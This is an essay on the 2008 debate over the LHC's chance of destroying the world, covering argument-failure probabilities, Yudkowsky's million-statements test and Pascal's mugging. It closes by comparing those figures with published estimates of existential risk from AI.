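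For the LHC, the three Oxford authors asked how small the two unknown probabilities would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society will accept 1,000 expected deaths, then P(X) must be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The product P(X|¬A)P(¬A) must be at least as small. They granted CERN a one-in-10,000 chance of argument failure, which they considered generous. This gives:

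P(X|¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.15%

They thought it "overly bold" to go below 0.15% without a substantive argument. One of Yudkowsky's commenters had already sketched one, writing that our theories are certainly wrong somewhere but much less likely to be wrong in just the way that would let us destroy the Earth. Most of physics would also still hold if a safety argument failed, so one might reasonably put P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given that failure, well below 0.15%.

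Many people would want a limit lower than 1,000 deaths. Kent guessed that most would accept no more than about ten certain deaths for an experiment like RHIC. At ten deaths, P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, would have to be below 0.0015%. Kent also scaled up Britain's safety rules for nuclear waste to the whole population, which gave a ceiling of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year on the chance of disaster. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, P(X|¬A) would then have to be below one in 100 billion per year.

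### Can another physics paper help?

Yudkowsky was most annoyed by the suggestion that physicists could do a little more analysis and then switch the LHC on. Once you accept "Maybe the analysis could be wrong, and who knows what happens then", he wrote, "there is no possible physics paper that can ever get rid of it". He was 75% sure that the speakers would have made the same argument with the same numbers whatever physicists had published. (A commenter took the 75% for a joke.)

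The paper recommends using more than one safety argument, because a second can still hold if the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. It praises Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, with evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs as successive safeguards. It also recommends having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team argue for the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

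Sandberg gave a cheerful example in *It is hard not to write satire* (2008). Opponents of the LHC had claimed in court that the liquid helium cooling its magnets might explode through cold fusion. The physicists Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath wrote a paper to rebut this, which Sandberg at first took for a parody. He counted about seven independent arguments against the explosion, including the long record of safe liquid helium use elsewhere. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance of all seven failing would be 10⁻²¹. At one in a hundred each, it would still be only 10⁻¹⁴. He added that he and his two co-authors were "emphatically not against the LHC".

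Multiplying like this requires the arguments to be independent. If there is a one-in-100,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all seven, the chance of total failure is at least one in 100,000, and an eighth argument with the same weakness wouldn't lower that minimum. The helium case is strong partly because its arguments are so different; experience with liquid helium, for example, doesn't depend on any theory of fusion.

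Yudkowsky's objection therefore answers one kind of doubt. More papers can remove arithmetic mistakes and bad models, but they can do little about the worry that physics as a whole is badly wrong, because they all rely on physics.

### Would the same reasoning forbid everything?

Mangano complained in Oxford that he could "apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything". According to Bailey, Ord replied that the estimate applied only to experiments that might end humanity, since people can recover from other mistakes. Bailey then asked him for another such experiment, and Ord reluctantly said he couldn't think of one.

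Yudkowsky proposed debating whether we should ban physics experiments in general whenever we can't be absolutely certain of the arguments that they are safe. He thought people would then remember more historical cases and notice more of the rule's consequences, including those elsewhere that they would miss if they debated only the LHC.

The paper considers the objection that its reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. It answers that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel. One of Schneier's readers, Rob Adams, responded by inventing the "pencilet", a theory on which a pencil that falls fast enough turns all matter into pencil. He gave the case against pencilets a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong and, if it was wrong, gave pencilets a 10% chance of being real. With 6 billion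 people on Earth, this makes 60,000 expected deaths per dropped pencil.

The obvious reply is that 10% is a ridiculous figure. Sandberg said much the same about killer tomatoes. He gave black holes a higher prior probability because they fit some physical theories that nobody has yet ruled out. But then we decide which dangers to take seriously by judging how plausible they are, and the formula can't make that judgment for us. The cancelling argument can also support running the LHC. Several readers suggested that its discoveries might one day save humanity, in which case not running it would carry a risk too.

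The philosopher Robert Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejected this style of reasoning. He was answering a painter and novelist who wanted the LHC stopped, but his criticism also applies to Ord. Crease distinguished "established" probabilities, such as those for coin tosses and human mortality, which come from sound principles and observed frequencies, from "fictive" ones, which come from assumptions that nobody has checked. He thought it would be folly to act on fictive probabilities, because people could then use unknown dangers to justify banning mobile phones, vaccines or poetry.

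Crease's distinction is useful, but it does not refute the paper. His criticism is much stronger for P(X|¬A), which has no observed frequencies, than for argument failure, which has some, even if they come from the wrong fields. Someone who ignores every fictive probability still has to decide whether to run a new experiment, and in practice will treat the unknown risk as zero.

The authors also applied their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should accept the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that we should raise it to one in a million. The average is:

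0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times the official figure, but the most alarming estimate always has the most influence on such averages. If we give a 1% chance of being right to a pessimist who puts the odds of disaster at one in a thousand, the average rises to at least one in 100,000. The method is therefore only as good as our judgment about which pessimists deserve that 1%.

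### Should anyone have put numbers on it?

Yudkowsky accepted the basic reasoning but objected to the numbers. If the speakers' argument had been only that the papers might be wrong, and that the LHC might then still destroy the world, he "would not have objected to its epistemology". But they put the probability that the papers were wrong at one in a thousand or more, and the probability of disaster in that case at another one in a thousand or more. He called these "numbers pulled out of thin air", and thought they gave shaky reasoning an air of authority. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He thought a person trying to catch a ball does better to trust practised instinct than to invent probabilities for where it will land.

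This criticism is a little unfair about the first number, which was supported by the retraction figures, but it applies to the second, since the paper itself admits that "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the safety arguments fail.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments. Most reasoning about society does not begin with measured quantities, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop Hanson from putting numbers on most of what he thought about. He recommended guessing a number and revising it at the slightest sign that it didn't fit with his other numbers, because this exposes mistakes. Another commenter thought it was better to guess the two factors and multiply them than to guess the final answer directly. Hanson acknowledged the danger of anchoring, which is when people stay too close to the first number they think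 of. A third commenter saw this as a reason not to guess a number at all.

Hanson wanted physicists to follow similar advice. In Symmetry's *LHC forecasts*, he complained in November 2008 that no prominent physicist had made predictions about the LHC's results precise enough to score. Scoring can correct a careless forecast about a new particle within a few years, but it can't correct a one-in-a-million estimate of the chance of the world ending, which is the number in dispute. That estimate can only be checked for consistency, and Yudkowsky agreed that numbers are useful for that.

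Multiplying the talk's two figures gives a risk of at least one in a million. This is also the low end of the estimate Ord later gave Bailey as his own, which ranged from one in a million to one in 10,000. *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* begins with the same number, though Yudkowsky does not mention the connection there. The talk's figure looks too high given his judgment about the button, but too low given his judgment about the million statements.

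## Which judgment should give way, and what follows for other existential risks?

Even without the coin calculation, Yudkowsky's preference for the LHC over the button conflicts with his doubt that he could make a million equally safe statements and be wrong only once. By September 2008, he had been using the million statements for months to test how sure anyone can be.

### The million-statements test

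Yudkowsky set out the test in *Infinite Certainty*, a January 2008 post on why nobody should be completely sure of anything, even that 2 + 2 = 4. By his reasoning, anyone who claims to be 99.9999% sure of something should be able to make a million "equally fraught" statements in a row with only about one mistake. That would take about a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He made the kind of mistake the post warns about when he put a trillion statements at a hundred human lifetimes, since at the same pace they would take about 12,000.

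Yudkowsky thought people might reach 99.99% certainty about 2 + 2 = 4, but not about "53 is a prime number", if they had to make 10,000 such claims and use a new method for each. He cited an anecdote from Peter de Blanc's (2008) blog post, also titled *Infinite Certainty*. In an online chat, de Blanc got someone to promise him $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime, then offered the same bet on 11, 13, 17 and so on. His opponent correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49 but accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, making one mistake in thirteen bets.

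Chris Hallquist drew a different lesson in *You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* (2013). A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, and none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 53, so it is prime. The person who lost $100 had got careless and stopped checking this way. If you are rightly 99.99% sure of each of 10,000 statements, about one of them should be false. But you can be rightly 99.99% sure of one statement without being able to think up 9,999 others that are just as certain. When Hallquist tried to type a list of certainties, he soon produced "1 + 0 = 10".

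The LHC version has the same difficulty. The arithmetic is correct, but you have to imagine 999,999 other statements of "equal authority", and you will probably imagine some that are less certain.

One commenter on the September post found an easy way to fill the list with statements about a published file of random bits. The first statement would be that the first twenty bits are not one particular sequence, the second that the next twenty are not another, and so on. Each statement has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being false, so a million of them should contain about one error. With forty bits per statement, the whole list would be very unlikely to contain even one error.

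So people can make a million statements this safe. But the commenter knew how safe they were because the probabilities of random bits are known. To decide whether the LHC statement belongs on the same list, we would already need to know the LHC's risk, which the test was supposed to estimate.

### Trusting the test

Unknown, the commenter who devised the money pump, trusted the test and thought that Yudkowsky's preference for the LHC over the button showed overconfidence.

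Anders Sandberg offered some support for this view in the comments. He thought people were very unlikely to get their error rate below 0.5% per statement or action without repeated checking, and that a round of checking typically finds about 80% of the errors. Getting from 0.5% to below one in a million would take six rounds, if each caught 80% of the remaining errors. Sandberg thought it overconfident to put the probability of an unlikely event much below one in a thousand without other evidence, but added that cosmic rays and knowledge of physics justify a smaller number.

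Another commenter, Roko, guessed that the LHC had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world, based on how often a minority of scientists turns out to be right. The commenter prase objected that there could be more than a thousand incompatible theories about how the Earth will be destroyed. If each had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Roko agreed that the rule could not apply everywhere.

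Anyone who cites human error to raise their estimate of the LHC's risk faces a serious problem. People are just as fallible when they say that a falling brick will not destroy the world, so we cannot use their fallibility alone to decide which dangers to take seriously.

Lotteries raise a similar problem. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning $10 million, so that it returns ten cents on average. If human error meant that nobody could put the chance of winning below one in a million, the ticket would seem to be worth at least $10, and everyone should buy one. A commenter discussing this example in 2010 concluded that the test was at fault. There may not be a million unrelated subjects on which anyone can be this confident, but lottery odds are still easy to calculate.

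### Trusting the preference

The blogger komponisto discussed Yudkowsky's LHC dilemma in *Advancing Certainty* (2010) and defended very high confidence. He suspected that the test was misleading because it makes people picture months of exhausting talk, during which anyone would make mistakes. He suggested instead imagining that you program your model of the world into a computer, feed in the evidence and get back a long list of verdicts, and then asking how many of them would be wrong.

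Komponisto thought that a probability should measure the strength of the evidence, and that doubts about a model need reasons beyond the fact that scientists have been wrong before. If we know why Lord Kelvin went wrong, we can avoid his mistake, and his failure is then weaker evidence about the reliability of present-day science. He therefore considered taking a disaster seriously without good evidence for it more dangerous than being overconfident that it won't happen.

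One commenter replied that in experiments, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 40% of the time. Komponisto agreed that such results should make physicists somewhat less confident, but asked how much less. If physicists calculate a fantastically small chance that a marble statue will wave its arm, Komponisto asked, should they raise it to 1% because of a survey?

They clearly shouldn't. But the imaginary computer removes only fatigue. If the model contains a mistake that nobody has noticed, the computer will repeat it a million times. Correcting Kelvin's error doesn't reveal the errors that physicists are making now.

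In a later exchange under Yudkowsky's post, for example, one commenter was "entirely prepared" to make a million statements as safe as the one about the LHC without expecting a single mistake, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions. Another pointed out that this argument has a gap if the black holes are electrically neutral. The first commenter had not known that a black hole might lose its charge. After looking at Giddings and Mangano's paper again, the commenter still thought it very unlikely that physics allows a black hole to lose its charge without evaporating, but not necessarily as unlikely as one in a million.

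### Bad arguments for true conclusions

The commenter's argument had a hole in it, but the LHC did not destroy the world. This distinction may explain part of Yudkowsky's inconsistency.

If a million safety papers each covered a different machine, and each paper had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, about a thousand papers would be flawed. If each machine with a flawed paper had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, the expected number of disasters would be 0.001. You could therefore expect about a thousand flawed papers and still be almost certain that none of the machines would destroy the world.

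Yudkowsky's question was about false statements, so only the disasters count as errors. If he was thinking of flawed reasoning when he said he would make more than one mistake, his answer was too pessimistic. But that holds only if disaster is very unlikely even when the paper is flawed. If a flawed paper leaves a one in a thousand chance of disaster, as in the example from *Probing the Improbable*, we should expect one disaster among the million machines, and the risk from each is again one in a million.

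### Leaving the clash alone

Yudkowsky did not choose which judgment should give way. In the July post, which Hallquist quotes, he said he would not "wave a magic wand" to make the inconsistency disappear. He compared that to quickly scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match.

Yudkowsky could have become consistent in a minute, without learning anything about black holes, by declaring that the LHC's risk was one in 100,000 and that he now preferred the button. An inconsistency shows that at least one belief is wrong, but someone who resolves it carelessly may discard the belief that was right.

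Yudkowsky's second example suggests that the problem isn't specific to particle physics. He would be more worried by a device with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world than by one that would destroy it if the Judeo-Christian God existed. Yet he did not think he could make a billion statements as safe as "There is no God" and be wrong only once.

The judgment about the million statements is the weaker evidence of the two judgments about the LHC, because it depends on a list that nobody has written. But this does not make the preference correct. A probability below one in a million has to come from the physics, through the overlapping safety arguments and how unlikely a disaster would be if they all failed.

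### What to believe when an argument fails

In December 2010, Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discussed commenters' estimates that the LHC had a 1 in 3 × 10²² or 1 in 10²⁵ chance of destroying the world. He accepted that both might be good estimates if the cosmic ray argument was sound, but objected that they left out the chance that it wasn't. For instance, the argument assumes that collisions caused by cosmic rays are just like the LHC's, which we have seen is not quite true.

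The first figure may be wrong even if the argument is sound. It is one divided by the number of cosmic ray impacts in CERN's safety review, so it appears to be the chance of disaster per collision. The Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, which alone supports a risk of roughly one in 100,000 for the whole programme. The Sun's survival lowers this to about one in a billion, which is still far higher than 1 in 3 × 10²².

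Alexander's main example is an election. A computer model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Your own estimate should be much lower, because programmers make mistakes more often than once in a billion times. Alexander argued that a possible mistake should move you towards 50%, even though it could just as easily have made the figure too low. Without the model you would start at about 50%, and only good evidence can take you far from there.

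A lottery is different. If a billion people enter, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion before you make any complicated argument. The lottery might be fixed, but you have no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so doubt about your model leaves his chance where it was. (Alexander mentions one exception in a footnote. The organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways, which is probably likelier than Bob winning normally.)

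The LHC falls somewhere between the election and the lottery. If the safety arguments fail, nobody should go back to a 50% chance of disaster, because most new machines do not destroy the world. But the LHC also differs from one lottery ticket among a billion, because some published theories predicted that it would make black holes. People who trust the million-statements test usually start from a higher probability of disaster than people who trust the button comparison, and Alexander's rule does not determine which starting point is right.

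### Yudkowsky's later answer

Yudkowsky returned to the many-statements argument in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), an essay about a problem he had named Pascal's mugging. In this problem, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginably large number of people. Even if you think the stranger is almost certainly lying, the number of lives can be so large that paying seems worthwhile for the tiny chance that the promise is true.

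In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the mugger asks his target whether he could make that many statements and be wrong only once. The target admits he couldn't, but still refuses to pay. He says his general fallibility cannot raise the probability of any statement someone happens to mention, because the probabilities of all the possibilities would then add up to more than 1. This is the objection prase had made to Roko. Yudkowsky concluded that a hypothesis must meet some standard before anyone needs to worry about rejecting it too confidently, but he didn't say what the standard was.

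The mugger then asks Yudkowsky to imagine that the sky splits open. Yudkowsky says he would become much less sure of his original estimate if this happened, but that imagining it is not enough. The mugger calls this inconsistent, and Yudkowsky agrees. He thinks some inconsistency is acceptable in a mind with limited computing power, which cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. The same point also weakens his 2008 calculation, in which he imagined 20 failures in a row to find out how dangerous he thought the LHC was. His reaction to such a run might show only that he would abandon his old estimate, without showing what that estimate was.

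In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by huge consequences when thinking about existential risk. He argued that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be a more probable danger to work on instead. He thought that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail.

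Yudkowsky added the important condition that people must not invent tiny probabilities to avoid an inconvenient problem. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thought Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as ten per cent, and suspected that Fermi would have named a smaller number if he had known what Rabi would say.

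### Does "we can't rule it out" mean 1%?

In 2025 the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell disagreed about how much weight to give unlikely claims with enormous consequences. They were debating longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities. The case for longtermism often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

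Thorstad argued that the evidence for this hypothesis was inconclusive, but Chappell replied that this was not enough to defeat longtermism. If you are 99% sure of a model in which little is at stake, and give 1% to one in which a vast future depends on us, the second model can still account for most of the expected value. A critic therefore has to show that its probability is negligible.

In December 2025 Thorstad called this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objected that people were assigning 1% to bold claims without offering new evidence for them. As a parody he proposed the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless claims of this kind can be made about the far future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all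 be true.

The strong form of the time of perils hypothesis requires existential risk to be something like 10 to 20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad did not think it obvious that this combination deserved a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He added that each use of the gambit lowers the overall probability. If an argument relies on three claims and each gets a 1% chance given the others, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

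Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. His 1% was an illustration, and his point was that we should not calculate the value of the future from the most likely model alone. He also denied that sceptics are entitled to treat their own low estimate as the default until someone refutes it. One commenter thought the carols were a poor comparison because people want to avoid disasters and will work to keep the risk low, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

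Chappell is right about the mathematics, and Thorstad is right that 1% needs a justification. A one-in-a-million chance that the LHC would kill 6.7 billion people is too serious to dismiss just because the LHC is probably safe. But if we assigned a 1% chance to every danger we can't rule out, the LHC's expected death toll would have been 67 million. Even Ord, who didn't want the LHC turned on, put the risk no higher than 1 in 10,000.

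### Risks of several per cent

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence are usually much higher. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that there is no scientific way to determine it, and the figures vary a lot. Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported that his own had risen from 3.38% in just over a year. A commenter on AI safety researcher Max Harms's post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* cited a 2024 survey of thousands of AI experts, whose median estimate was 5%, and said that expert forecasters put the risk below 1%.

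Allowing for a flawed argument affects these estimates much less than it affects the LHC's. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the risk is 1% if it is wrong. Both numbers are only for illustration:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | about 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 17.42% | 15.8% |
| 99% | 89.2% |

The first risk becomes about a million times larger, while the other three fall by about a tenth or less. For someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, doubt about the argument therefore lowers the estimated risk.

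Yudkowsky now holds such a view about superhuman AI, and he and Nate Soares argue for it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called the book's main claim unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. If the pessimistic answer to each question has a 90% chance of being right, given that the pessimistic answers before it are right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. At 80% each, it is 51%.

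This calculation can also mislead. In his 2013 essay on Pascal's wager, Yudkowsky complained that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing every step it requires and none of the alternative routes to it. AI might cause a catastrophe in some way that the book doesn't describe, and the calculation has to add the probability of that. But the total is still well short of certainty unless the alternatives are very likely too.

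Yudkowsky ends *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* by saying that shutting down the LHC was not worth the money, time or political effort, when people could use the same resources to worry about superhuman intelligence or nanotechnology. He could say this without resolving his inconsistency, because if the risk from AI is 5%, it is 50,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk from the LHC, and 5,000 times as large as a one-in-100,000 risk. That comparison gives a campaigner a good reason to work on AI, but it would not have helped CERN's managers decide whether the physics was worth the risk from their own machine.
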